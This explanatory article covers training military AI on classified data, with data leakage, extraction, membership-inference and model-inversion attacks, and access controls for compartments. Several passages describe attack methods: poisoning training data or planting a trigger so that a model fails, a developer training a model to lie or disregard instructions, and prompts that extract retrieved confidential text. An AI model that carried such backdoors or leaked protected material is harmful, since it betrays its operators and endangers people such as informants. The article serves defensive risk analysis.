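# Data protection standards and vetted training pipelines for military AI

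## What does it mean to train a military AI system on classified data?

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and training sets their values. Training a military system on classified data means adjusting its weights using material that a government keeps secret, such as intelligence reports, satellite and drone imagery, and radar and sonar recordings. Armed forces want this because the models that companies build from public text and pictures lack much of the vocabulary of military work and most of its facts. But once a secret has shaped the weights, it is no longer only in a file that someone can lock away or delete. It is hard to remove from the model, and a false record in the training data is just as hard to remove.

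In military AI, "data protection" means guarding secrecy (only people entitled to the information obtain it) and integrity (nobody has tampered with it), whereas in civilian law it chiefly means protecting individuals' privacy. Classified files do contain personal details, especially informants' names, but officials guard these for much the same security reasons as they guard a submarine's position.

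### Pretraining, fine-tuning and retrieval

Suppose an analyst follows a foreign armoured brigade and has an assistant, a language model, to help with the reading. The assistant starts life in pretraining, when a company trains a general-purpose model (a base model) on an enormous body of mostly public text. The training program cuts the text into short pieces called tokens. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the program scores the result with a quantity called the loss:

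L(w) = −Σ log p_w(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here w stands for the weights and xₜ for the token that actually comes next, so the loss is high when the model gave that token a low probability. The program then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the loss, w ← w − η∇L(w), where η sets the step size and ∇L(w) is the slope of the loss with respect to each weight. It repeats this over the whole body of text. The analyst's assistant gets its English, its ability to summarise, and its knowledge of what the open press has printed about tanks from this stage.

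Fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on a smaller, specialised body of data. Suppose a classified report contains the sentence "the brigade's fuel reserve covers nine days". Before fine-tuning, the model might give the word "nine" a probability of 0.05, for a loss of 3.0. After several passes over the report, the probability might be 0.6 and the loss 0.5. Nobody instructed the program to store the figure, but storing it is one way to reduce the loss. Much of what a model learns in fine-tuning is harmless, such as the layout of a brief or the meaning of an abbreviation, but it learns secrets through the same calculation. Testing is needed to establish how often someone can extract such sentences from the model.

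An article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence professionals, describes fine-tuning in stages. Engineers first train the model on unclassified military material so that it can structure a brief and answer a request for information. They then move it to an air-gapped system, which has no connection to the internet, and train it on curated libraries of classified data about, for instance, the real capabilities of a rival navy. This order makes sense because engineers can find most of their mistakes in the first stage, when mistakes can't expose secrets.

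Retrieval does not change the model's weights. When the analyst asks what the brigade did this week, search software finds the closest matching reports in an index, and the model composes an answer from those passages. If an administrator withdraws a report from the index, the assistant can no longer draw on it. Removing the same report from a fine-tuned model is much harder, and the only sure method is to retrain from a copy that never trained on it. Retrieval also lets the software check what the person asking is allowed to see, which makes it appealing as a safeguard. However, the answer depends on the search finding the right document, and a handful of passages will not convey a pattern spread thinly over ten thousand reports. Retrieval also does not keep classified data out of the system, since the index, the questions and the stored answers all contain it.

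Much military AI works with images rather than text. A model that recognises vehicles in drone video, for example, may be pretrained on millions of ordinary photographs, from which it learns to detect edges, textures and shapes in general. For fine-tuning, people draw boxes around the vehicles in military imagery and label each one, and the program lowers −log p_w(correct label | image) in the same small steps as before. A library of reference images for comparison is a loose counterpart to retrieval, but a small aircraft may have neither the time nor the connection to consult one.

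The secrets in such a model are also different. It outputs a label and a position on the screen, so it cannot leak a paragraph of text. But the training images may show how sharp a sensor's picture is and where the sensor was pointing, and an opponent can learn from the list of labels alone which vehicles the operator can tell apart. The model's weaknesses are sensitive too, because an army that knew which paint scheme made the model miss a tank would repaint its tanks.

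### Levels, compartments and enclaves

The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret, depending on whether officials expect its disclosure to cause damage, serious damage or exceptionally grave damage to national security. Many documents take their level from their sources, a practice called derivative classification. For example, an author who draws on a secret report marks the new text secret as well. It is far from clear how this practice applies to a trained model's weights, a file that can contain several hundred billion numbers.

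Compartments restrict access separately from classification levels. A compartment is a body of information, often everything from one source or collection method, open only to people its managers have specifically admitted, so a top secret clearance alone is not enough. Need-to-know narrows access further by limiting people to what their own work requires, whatever their clearances. These rules treat information as separable pieces, each with its own list of readers, which does not fit a model trained on all the pieces at once. Fortune (2026), in an April article on AI and intelligence secrets, asked what happens when every analyst's assistant has absorbed everything an agency holds, and quoted the reply that "compartmentalization goes out the window". That fairly describes a single model fine-tuned on everything and open to everyone, which is the worst design available, but it applies less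 to a model trained on one compartment for the people admitted to it.

Any such arrangement depends on correct markings, because a program that gathers training data will sort documents by their labels. The Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025) is unhappy with its own marking system. In October 2026 it began a pilot programme that uses AI to manage classification. According to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026), the memo behind the programme blamed outdated classification and declassification procedures for "dysfunction" that endangers the department's mission.

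Classified computing takes place in enclaves, isolated environments that officials have approved for a given level of secrecy, with controls on whatever enters or leaves. The Pentagon grades cloud environments by Impact Level (IL). IL5 covers sensitive but unclassified data, and IL6 covers secret data. IL7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems (Breaking Defense, 2026).

Before a system can be used in a classified environment, it needs an authorisation to operate. A responsible official reviews the evidence about its security, decides that the remaining risk is acceptable, and answers for that decision. The authorisation applies to a particular system in a particular setting. Permission to run a finished model inside an enclave is therefore not permission to train one there, because training produces new weights that the official has never reviewed.

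### The March 2026 plan

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing a US defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing plans to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Training would use a copy of a company's model in a data centre accredited for classified projects. The government would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would see it only in rare cases and with the right clearance. The Decoder, a technology news site, wrote in its summary of the report that companies' models on classified systems had until then processed secret documents without being trained on them, whereas the new plan would embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models themselves. The Pentagon planned first to test how well models performed after training on unclassified data.

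The new part of the plan is training general language models on classified data. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, an effort to have software pick out objects in military drone video, so the idea of fitting image models to military footage is almost a decade older than the plan.

Ownership of the data does not settle who owns the new weights, who may copy them, or whether anything engineers learn from the exercise may be used in a company's commercial products, and the plan as reported leaves these questions open. A clearance requirement governs who may see the documents, but does not by itself govern who may query the resulting model.

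There is no public confirmation that training on classified data has begun. The nearest evidence comes from contracts that the news site The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. Its *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The agreements allowed the companies to receive "benchmarks datasets" for military uses and briefings on missions and threats. They also described future "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. A later OpenAI contract document, described in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), goes a little further by listing "Testing, Evaluation, and Refinement of OpenAI Mission Models", meaning models designed for national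 security, among the company's deliverables.

This evidence is only suggestive. "Refinement" could mean fine-tuning on secret reports, but it could as easily mean fine-tuning on invented examples or training a model to refuse fewer requests. The same document described the mission models as having "minimal refusal rates", which fits the last reading. OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft and the final contract lacks those words. The version signed on 27 February 2026 keeps the heading about refinement, but the government blacked out all the text beneath it.

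### What is in use now

For unclassified work, the Pentagon has GenAI.mil, a portal that gives its staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and a potential audience of more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It had almost 1.7 million users by early July 2026, according to *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026). The portal added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models on 31 August. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that all three are approved at IL5, so users may give them sensitive material but nothing classified.

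On 1 May 2026, the War Department announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle to deploy their AI on the classified IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". The announcement covers deployment and does not mention training on classified data. Its first version named seven companies, and Oracle joined later that day. The list includes both model developers and firms better known for chips or cloud computing, which suggests that one working system can depend on many companies. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic, whose Claude models the military was already using on classified systems, was not included because of a dispute over limits on military use.

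The Pentagon moved quickly to replace Claude. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other suppliers, including everything on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's targeting and intelligence software. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports Michael's view that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Switching models on this scale is fairly easy while the secrets stay in documents outside the model. If the Pentagon had already fine-tuned Claude on classified reports, it would have had to repeat the training on each successor and decide what to do with the old weights.

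### Leakage, sabotage and who might cause them

Training a military AI system on classified data creates two dangers, leakage and sabotage. Leakage occurs when the model reveals secrets to someone who should not have them. That person may be a foreign spy or a cleared colleague with no need to know, and the rules treat both cases as breaches. Security officers call it spillage when classified information reaches any system or person not authorised to hold it. Sabotage occurs when someone corrupts the data or the model so that the system fails, perhaps only when a chosen signal appears.

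Foreign intelligence services have reason to attempt both theft and sabotage. The weights of a fine-tuned model would be an attractive target because one set of files might hold traces of thousands of reports. Sabotage may not require a break-in, since a foreign service can publish false material on the open internet, where companies gather text for pretraining. Much classified data also consists of observations of foreign armed forces, which can influence what is observed. For example, an army can park decoys under a satellite's path so that misleading images enter its opponent's training data.

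Insiders start with lawful access. A labeller who tags missile launchers as lorries damages an image model without copying any files, and an analyst can ask an AI assistant for information that a custodian of classified documents would have refused to give. Some insiders cause harm by accident. An engineer in a hurry who loads the wrong folder into a training run can cause a leak as serious as deliberate theft.

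The Pentagon worries openly about its suppliers. In a podcast appearance that Fortune (2026) covered in March, Michael said a rogue developer might "poison the model", train it to produce falsehoods on purpose, or make it disregard instructions. He was in the middle of the quarrel with Anthropic and was describing a possibility, so the remark is not evidence that anyone has tried it. The worry is still reasonable, and it applies to every company on the May list and to the smaller firms that label data or maintain software for them. Suppliers' employees can also become insiders. OpenAI's contract of 27 February provides for company engineers to work inside the military, and The Intercept found that they may be posted to combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations.

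The last route is the capture of equipment. If a model runs on a drone or a vehicle, an enemy who recovers the wreck may also recover the weights. The captors can then query the model unobserved, as often as they like, and test camouflage until they find some that works. OpenAI avoids this risk by refusing to put its models on such devices; *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) limits the military to a cloud service. But a vehicle recogniser on a drone needs its weights on board if it must keep working when the enemy jams the radio link.

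## What can a trained model reveal about its training data?

The weights recovered from a crashed drone may contain some of the model's training data, although nobody can read a report or a photograph directly from the long list of numbers. Memorisation is the storing of particular training examples in a model's weights, in a form that sometimes lets people recover them, whereas generalisation is the learning of patterns that hold across many examples. The two are easy to confuse when looking only at a model's answers. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a sum that appears in the training data. A model that answers it correctly may have stored that line, or may be able to do arithmetic.

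They separate the two by measuring compression. With the help of a model that gives a text x the probability p(x), software can encode the text in about −log₂ p(x) bits, so a predictable text takes up little room. They then compare the trained model with a reference model that has learned the general patterns of the data but not this text, and count the bits saved as memorised:

memorised bits = log₂ p_w(x) − log₂ p_ref(x), or zero if the result is negative.

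For example, a report used in fine-tuning might put a brigade's fuel reserve at nine days. If fine-tuning raises the probability the model gives to "nine" from 0.05 to 0.6, the model has memorised log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.05), or about 3.6 bits, of that report, measured against the model before fine-tuning.

### How much a model could hold

Morris and colleagues estimated the upper limit by training small language models on random strings. Random data has no patterns, so a model that predicts it better than chance must have stored it. They gave models of 100,000 to 20 million parameters (a parameter is, for this purpose, one weight) more and more strings until the stored total stopped growing. It levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate a model with 8 billion parameters has room for

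8 billion × 3.6 bits = 28.8 billion bits = 3.6 gigabytes.

A million reports of two kilobytes each come to 2 gigabytes. In theory, the model could easily store the whole corpus, because English text compresses well. But the storage rate is uncertain. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares it with an earlier estimate of 2 bits per parameter, which would give the same model room for 2 gigabytes. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and found a rate of about 0.8 bits, or 0.8 gigabytes.

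Capacity is an upper limit, and models normally memorise far less. Morris and colleagues reached the limit by training models for a million steps on data with no general patterns to learn, but a base model's weights already hold what it learned in pretraining when fine-tuning starts. One 8-billion-parameter model they mention was trained on 15 trillion tokens, about 7 terabytes of text, which is roughly 2,000 times its capacity. When they trained models on real text, the models memorised until they reached capacity, then retained less about individual examples as they learned general patterns. A model fine-tuned for a few passes over a million reports will therefore memorise only fragments of them.

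A model can expose sensitive information even if it stores only fragments of the reports. A ten-letter name takes 80 bits uncompressed, so one name from each of the million reports would need 10 megabytes, less than 0.3 per cent of the ceiling. The calculation can rule out that the model stores all its training data, but it can't show that the model is safe.

### Queries or weights

Researchers measure leakage by attacking models, using three main methods. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups these methods as attacks that lead from the model back to the data.

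| Attack | What the attacker learns | Least access needed | What the attacker usually needs to know already |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Text from the training data | Queries | Some words that stood near the secret |
| Membership inference | Whether a given record was in the training data | Queries, usually with the model's probabilities or confidence scores | The record, or much of it |
| Model inversion | What a class of training images looks like | Queries, though weights help | The general kind of image involved |

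An attacker who can only send queries has to go through an interface that an administrator can log, limit or switch off. An attacker who captures the weights avoids those controls and can also follow the calculations inside the model. But withholding the weights is not a complete defence. Shumaker, Carpenter and colleagues note in *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) that image-generating software can make a query-only attack work better than the equivalent attack using the weights.

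### Long passages and short secrets

The usual extraction test gives a model the start of a passage from its training data and checks whether it continues word for word. The chance that it does so is the product of the chances of each token:

p(continuation) = Π p_w(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Even if a model gives every correct token a probability of 0.9, it will reproduce a run of fifty tokens only about once in 200 attempts, because these probabilities multiply. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) counted a fifty-token run as extractable if its probability was at least 0.1 per cent. They applied this test along the full length of 200 books, using 14 models with public weights.

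Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, could reproduce about 0.6 per cent of randomly chosen passages from the collection the books came from. But it had memorised nearly all of Orwell's *1984* and about 96 per cent of the first Harry Potter novel. When Cooper and colleagues gave it the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it wrote out the entire book almost exactly. They also tested books published after the Llama models were trained, and a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. They could extract only famous quotations and copyright notices, so lucky guessing does not explain the main result. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes recovering book text from commercial models through queries alone, though not in every case.

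Popular novels are a poor stand-in for secret reports because they are copied and quoted all over the web. A short string in an obscure document is closer to the military case. Maricato (2026), in *Leak It*, took 500 documents from the public training data of the Pythia models, each containing a real email address or telephone number, and gave each model the text just before it. The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, produced the exact address or number for 83 of the documents (16.6 per cent) when given that text but not when given unrelated text. The comparison with unrelated text was needed because a model may produce a very common address in any context. Leakage was about three times as frequent in computer code as in prose, where it was 12.1 per cent.

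### What raises leakage, and what lowers it

Both of those studies concern pretraining, but for classified data the main question is fine-tuning. *TRAP* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that fine-tuned models leak personal information at higher rates. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) ran the most useful recent experiment, in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They added 800 email addresses and telephone numbers to 75,000 ordinary training examples, and varied how many times each one appeared, from once to fifty times. They then fine-tuned four models of one to two billion parameters on this data and tried to recover the addresses and numbers by querying the models.

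The models leaked far more of the strings that appeared often in their training data. Llama-3.2-1B leaked 16 per cent of the strings that appeared five times, 64 per cent of those that appeared ten times and 95 per cent of those that appeared twenty times. Gemma-2-2B leaked 47 per cent at five appearances. Gemma-3-1B leaked almost nothing up to ten appearances, but 62 per cent at fifty. In a further test on Gemma-2-2B, Noor and colleagues used the same 50 strings at every repetition level, and extraction rose from zero at one appearance to 90 per cent at ten. Each model went through the data three times, so ten appearances meant up to thirty exposures.

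These results come from small models and simple secrets, and the exact thresholds will not carry over to a large model trained on intelligence reports. But because the thresholds differ between models, no fixed number of repetitions is safe for every base model. Intelligence files also contain a lot of repetition. A source's code name may appear in the original report, the daily summary, the weekly summary and every later assessment that cites them.

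Repetition makes a given secret more likely to leak, but a security officer can't find the vulnerable secrets merely by counting how often each one appears. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that frequency is a poor predictor of which personal details a fine-tuned model stores. This is compatible with the result of the controlled experiment, because frequent strings in a natural collection of documents also differ from infrequent ones in length, position and context, and those differences can hide the effect of repetition. The 2026 study also found that extraction rates differed between seven languages even within one model, so a test in English is weak evidence about leakage from reports in Russian or Chinese.

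Rarity also raises the risk. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of medical applications, reports that models memorise rare and unique sequences at much higher rates than common text. "Rare" here means unusual in the language as a whole, so a rare string can still be repeated often in the training data. A model can predict a common phrase from general patterns, but it can predict an arbitrary string only by storing it. The worst case is therefore a string, such as a code name, that appears many times in the training data and nowhere else in the world.

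Larger models generally leak more of their training data. In the Pythia experiment, Maricato found that the share of documents that leaked rose from 5.6 per cent in a model with 410 million parameters to 16.6 per cent in one with 6.9 billion. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models memorised much more when fine-tuning changed their weights, but that memorisation stayed low at every size when developers adapted the model through its prompts instead.

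Several cheap remedies are less reliable than they sound:

- **Removing duplicates:** Maricato compared a Pythia model with a twin trained on a corpus without near-identical documents, and found no detectable improvement (12.8 against 14.0 per cent). The twin had gone through its smaller corpus about one and a half times, which may have cancelled a benefit.
- **Training fewer weights:** LoRA is a popular method that leaves the base model alone and trains a small set of added weights. The title of *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) sums up its result, but Noor and colleagues used LoRA throughout and still recovered most of the heavily repeated strings from some models.
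- **Limiting each example's influence:** Capping the size of the adjustment that any one example can cause delayed leakage in two of the four models that Noor and colleagues tested. In Gemma-3-1B it made leakage worse at fifty appearances, 83 per cent against 62.

Only differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to such capped adjustments, brought extraction to zero in all four models, and it cost them accuracy.

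### Was this record in the training set?

Membership inference works because models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they trained on. An attacker gives the model a record and uses its confidence to guess whether the record was in the training data. Researchers usually report the result as an AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen training record scores higher than a randomly chosen outside record. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

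To use this attack, the attacker must already have the record. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (2025) notes that an attacker targeting a patient needs prior knowledge of the person and learns only that the person is in the data. In intelligence work, however, the presence of a record in the data can itself be secret. For example, a foreign ministry has the originals of its own telegrams. If it could establish that an American model had trained on one of them, it would know that someone was reading its traffic.

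Membership inference attacks work only moderately well against large pretrained models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 comparison models of up to a billion parameters to make the attack as strong as possible. The AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training. It rose when models were trained on the same data repeatedly, reaching 0.797 after ten passes in one case.

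Classified fine-tuning looks more like the repeated case because it uses a small body of data, often several times over. Studies of fine-tuned models report much stronger attacks. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) reports an attack on GPT-2, an old and small model, that identified 66.3 per cent of training records while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of other records. The best earlier method identified 17.5 per cent at the same false-positive rate. *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more modest result, an average AUC of 0.826 over six datasets, and finds that attacks without a reference model for comparison do little better than chance. If an army fine-tunes a publicly available base model, attackers can use that base model as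 a good reference.

Membership scores are quick to compute, but they don't show which secrets someone could extract, so a tester has to attempt both membership inference and extraction. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 records that their attack flagged most confidently, 713 of which were training records, and could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. The easiest would have taken some 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success. Noor and colleagues tested whether three such scores could identify the strings that leaked, and the best had an AUC of only 0.691.

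### A test pipeline for captured image models

Model inversion is the main concern for a vehicle recogniser, which has no text to give away. Inversion reverses training: the attacker holds the weights fixed and changes an image until the model is confident of the label. In outline, the attacker looks for

x̂ = arg max [log p_w(label | x) + λ log q(x)]

where q(x) expresses how much x looks like a real picture and λ sets how much that counts. The result is usually a composite that shows what the model associates with "tank", and only in bad cases resembles a particular training photograph.

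Shumaker and colleagues, who work at the contractor Concurrent Technologies Corporation and the US Military Academy at West Point, built an automated way to measure this risk before a model is deployed. They assume an enemy has captured the model or can query it. Their pipeline repeatedly runs an inversion attack on an image classifier to reconstruct a set of images for each class, then has a vision-language model (one that handles both images and text) describe each image in writing. It then calculates four percentages, averages them with equal weights by default, and rates the model's risk as low (below 55), medium (55 to 65) or high (above 65).

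The first test used STL-10, a public collection of everyday images in ten classes. Of three common classifier designs, VGG16 was high risk, MobileNetV2 was medium, and ResNet50 was low or on the border of medium. Making 100 reconstructions per class instead of 10 did not raise the risk, which suggests that testers can use the smaller number. But the rating also depended on the attack the tester chose. A slower inversion method, which took 48 hours in its most demanding version, gave VGG16 a score of 60.72, which is medium risk.

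In the trial closest to military use, a VGG16 model sorted pictures into five classes: air defence, self-propelled artillery, tanks, and two families of Soviet-designed armoured vehicle, the BMP and the BTR. Shumaker and colleagues ran the trial once with standard tools and once with tools they had adapted using the military pictures, to represent a very well-informed attacker.

| Score | What it measures | Standard tools (%) | Adapted tools (%) |
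|---|---|---|---|
| Quality loss | Reconstructions that a separate classifier puts in the right class | 100.00 | 97.00 |
| Feature loss | Reconstructions whose class software can work out from the written description | 14.64 | 27.66 |
| Label loss | Reconstructions that a vision-language model matches to the right label | 25.84 | 33.18 |
| Model-stealing loss | Original training images that a copycat model, built with the reconstructions, classifies correctly | 23.28 | 26.33 |
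| Average | | 40.94 | 46.04 |

Both averages fall in the low band, but they are weak evidence that the model was safe. The target model classified only about 70 per cent of new images correctly, and Shumaker and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to that. A better model, which an army would want to field, might leak more.

The measurements were also unreliable. The vision-language model behind the label score correctly labelled only 11 per cent of real test photographs of the vehicles before adaptation and 36 per cent after it, while random guessing among five classes gives 20 per cent. A low label score therefore can't establish that a reconstruction fails to show a vehicle. The quality score is inflated, because the pipeline keeps only reconstructions that the target model itself classifies correctly, which pushes the score towards 100.

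Most importantly, all four scores concern classes. They indicate whether a captor could work out what the model is for and build a substitute, but they do not measure whether the captor could recover a particular satellite image. "Low risk" therefore does not mean that the training images are safe. The pipeline is still a sensible start on a problem for which its designers found no existing toolkit.

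### Is a low average reassuring?

A supporter of training on classified data could fairly reply that most of these averages are small. If a model can reproduce 0.6 per cent of its training passages, the other 99.4 per cent are safe from that test, and few security measures do as well.

Secrets differ in value, and leakage is uneven. The 0.6 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B included virtually the whole of *1984*. Leaking a single informant's name can get someone killed. Suppose that a training set names 1,000 informants and that each name has a 0.1 per cent chance of being recoverable. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one name is recoverable is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

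Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, provide the clearest evidence that a low average risk can hide a high risk to some individuals. For each of seven medical datasets, including X-rays and other images, they trained 200 models on random subsets of the patients, then compared the models trained on each patient's records with those that were not. Membership inference was often little better than guessing across all records, but nearly perfect for some individuals. On a set of skin images, the share of patients for whom it reached an AUC of at least 0.95 rose from none in the smallest model to one in ten in the largest. Patients from groups with few records in the data were often over-represented among the most exposed. By analogy, the images most at risk in a military model may be those of vehicles or sites that a sensor has captured only a few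 times, and those are likely to be the hardest to obtain and the most secret.

A better defence of the low average is that the experiments make extraction easier than it would be for a real attacker. The experimenters have the correct answers and the surrounding text, whereas a spy who gets a name out of a model has to decide whether it is real or invented. This is a serious obstacle for an outsider, but a much smaller one for a cleared colleague with no need to know, who has read related reports, can phrase a question in the right terms and may be able to check the answer.

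For hospitals, the researchers who studied the medical models similarly want developers to assess the risk to each individual before releasing a model, and to control access strictly (Technical University of Munich [TUM], 2026). For informants' names, that would mean trying to extract every one. Testing a sample is not enough. If testers try 300 names and recover none, up to 1 per cent of the names could still be recoverable at the 95 per cent confidence level, which is ten people in a file of 1,000 informants.

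## Can a model respect need-to-know?

It is hard to keep information in a trained model from cleared staff who have no need to know it, because they are authorised to use the model. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) quotes two former CIA analysts on the problem. Emily Harding, who now studies defence technology at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, calls it a Catch-22: "Feed it enough, it knows too much", but a model fed too little can't do its job. Brian Raymond, who runs the data company Unstructured, imagines an analyst who covers Iraq and has no need to see covert sources' reports on Chinese military technology. With an assistant trained on all the agency's files, that analyst could ask for the real names of the agency's sources in some part of Asia.

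Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, similarly worries that under the Pentagon's March 2026 plan, the whole department would share one model and people could get answers above their clearance. He does not expect the secrets to reach the public, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*.

Harding's dilemma assumes that a useful model must learn from many compartments, and that it may repeat what it has learned to anyone who uses it. Extraction experiments support the second assumption well. The first is weaker, since an assistant for Iraq analysts needs the Iraq files but may not need the China files. The dilemma is most serious for people whose job is to connect separate files, and for an agency that wants to pay for one model instead of many.

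### Retrieval with permission checks

Retrieval is the usual remedy today, and it keeps the secrets out of the model's weights. In the systems that German describes, software converts each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. It then searches only a library that the analyst is allowed to read. An Iraq analyst who asks about China gets nothing, because the library contains no files on China and the model never trained on any. Many of these systems also delete the questions and answers when the session ends. Ask Sage, which sells such an interface, had 14,000 subscribing teams across 27 US government agencies in April 2026.

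The software has to check permissions before the model receives a passage. *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes attacks that extracted the retrieved text from nine open models and 25 commercial chatbots every time, in at most two queries. Instructing a model to keep a passage confidential therefore gives very little protection. The model should not do the checking either. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025) cites a benchmark on which GPT-4.1, a strong model at the time, struggled to follow several access rules that interacted. Newer models may do better, but an ordinary database lookup avoids any risk of misreading a permission. For systems that also follow links between documents, *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a defence that repeats the check at every link.

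Permission checks make searching slower or storage larger. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, compare two extreme designs. A single index for everyone saves space, but the search wastes effort on passages that the user may not see. They estimate the extra work with an inflation factor:

λ = passages in the index ÷ passages in the index that this user may read

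If an analyst may read only one passage in fifty, the search must consider about fifty times as many candidates to avoid missing relevant reports. Building a separate index for each combination of roles avoids this extra work but stores every shared passage several times. Han and colleagues' method copies some groups of passages and merges others within a storage limit. It answered single-role queries 2.2 to 5.6 times faster than SIEVE, an earlier method. The extra computation and storage are ordinary engineering problems that a defence ministry can handle.

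Retrieval does worse on questions about a whole collection. *Towards Global Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this with more than 13,000 questions about some 2,000 résumés. The questions required counting, sorting or finding extremes, such as which profession has the longest average experience. The best existing method scored 1.51 out of 100 on F1, a measure that penalises both wrong and missing content. The paper's own method, which retrieves whole documents and passes the arithmetic to separate tools, scored 6.63. A military equivalent would be asking which of forty brigades ran short of fuel most often this year.

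But that doesn't mean the agency should train on the reports instead. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026) notes that earlier studies found continued pretraining poor at teaching models new or thinly documented facts, and most intelligence is one or the other. Luo and colleagues also used a model with 14 billion parameters, which is small by the standards of late 2026. A current AI agent could write a program that reads every permitted report and counts the fuel shortages. Training is more likely to add skill in reading the reports. *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) got its best results by supplying the retrieved text and also encoding it in added weights, so an agency that relies on retrieval alone loses some performance.

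### A separate model for each combination

An agency that wants the benefits of training could train a separate model for each set of permissions. A person is either admitted to each compartment or not, so n compartments allow 2ⁿ combinations. Ten compartments allow 1,024, including the one for people admitted to none. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) calls separately trained models the gold standard, because nobody can extract data from a model that wasn't trained on it, but considers the cost prohibitive for the largest models.

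Fine-tuning takes much less computing power than pretraining, so producing 1,024 models is more feasible than it sounds. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes, and 1,024 copies need about 143 terabytes, which is not much for a data centre. Keeping them up to date is harder. Each compartment belongs to half of the combinations, so if an agency withdraws a single report, it must retrain 512 models, then test and authorise them again. In practice, many combinations would have no users. If analysts admitted to several compartments used a separate model for each, the agency would need only eleven models, including one for people with no compartments. However, no model could then connect reports from different compartments, and an analyst may have been admitted to more than one for exactly that purpose.

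The guarantee also depends on correct markings. When Roland and colleagues labelled only half of the training data and treated the rest as unrestricted, models that should have lacked a subject knew as much about it as a model given 85% of normal training, so separate training had removed very little. The Pentagon complains of "dysfunction" in its own classification procedures, and could easily build many models that each contain secrets they should not.

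### Modules that switch on and off

A modular model keeps what it learns from each compartment in a separate set of weights, which software can switch off for users without access to that compartment. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) builds one from a public base model with 7 billion parameters. Each owner of a closed dataset takes a copy of the public model, freezes it, and trains one additional module, called an expert, on its own data. The developers then join the experts into a single model, in which a component called the router selects the experts that process each token. The owners never pool their data. This suits military compartments because a compartment's managers could train an expert inside their own enclave and hand over only the weights.

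The separation reduced accuracy only slightly. In a version with four datasets, the public model averaged 36.9 across a range of tests, and FlexOlmo averaged 47.8. A model trained on all the data together, with twice as much computation, averaged 51.5. Removing an expert removes its data from the model. When Shi and colleagues removed the expert trained on news, the model became worse at writing news and changed little elsewhere.

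Removal may be incomplete if the developers take an optional last step that Shi and colleagues describe. Each owner picks public documents that resemble its closed ones, and the developers use them to adjust the whole router, which may then carry a faint trace of every dataset. A cautious agency should skip this step, although doing so lowers the average score from 47.8 to 46.7.

An expert can still leak its training data while it is switched on. Shi and colleagues tried to extract 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset and succeeded with 0.7 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for a model that had never trained on them. They advise owners of sensitive data to add differential privacy. Modules separate compartments, but they do not stop a person inside a compartment from obtaining details that their work does not require.

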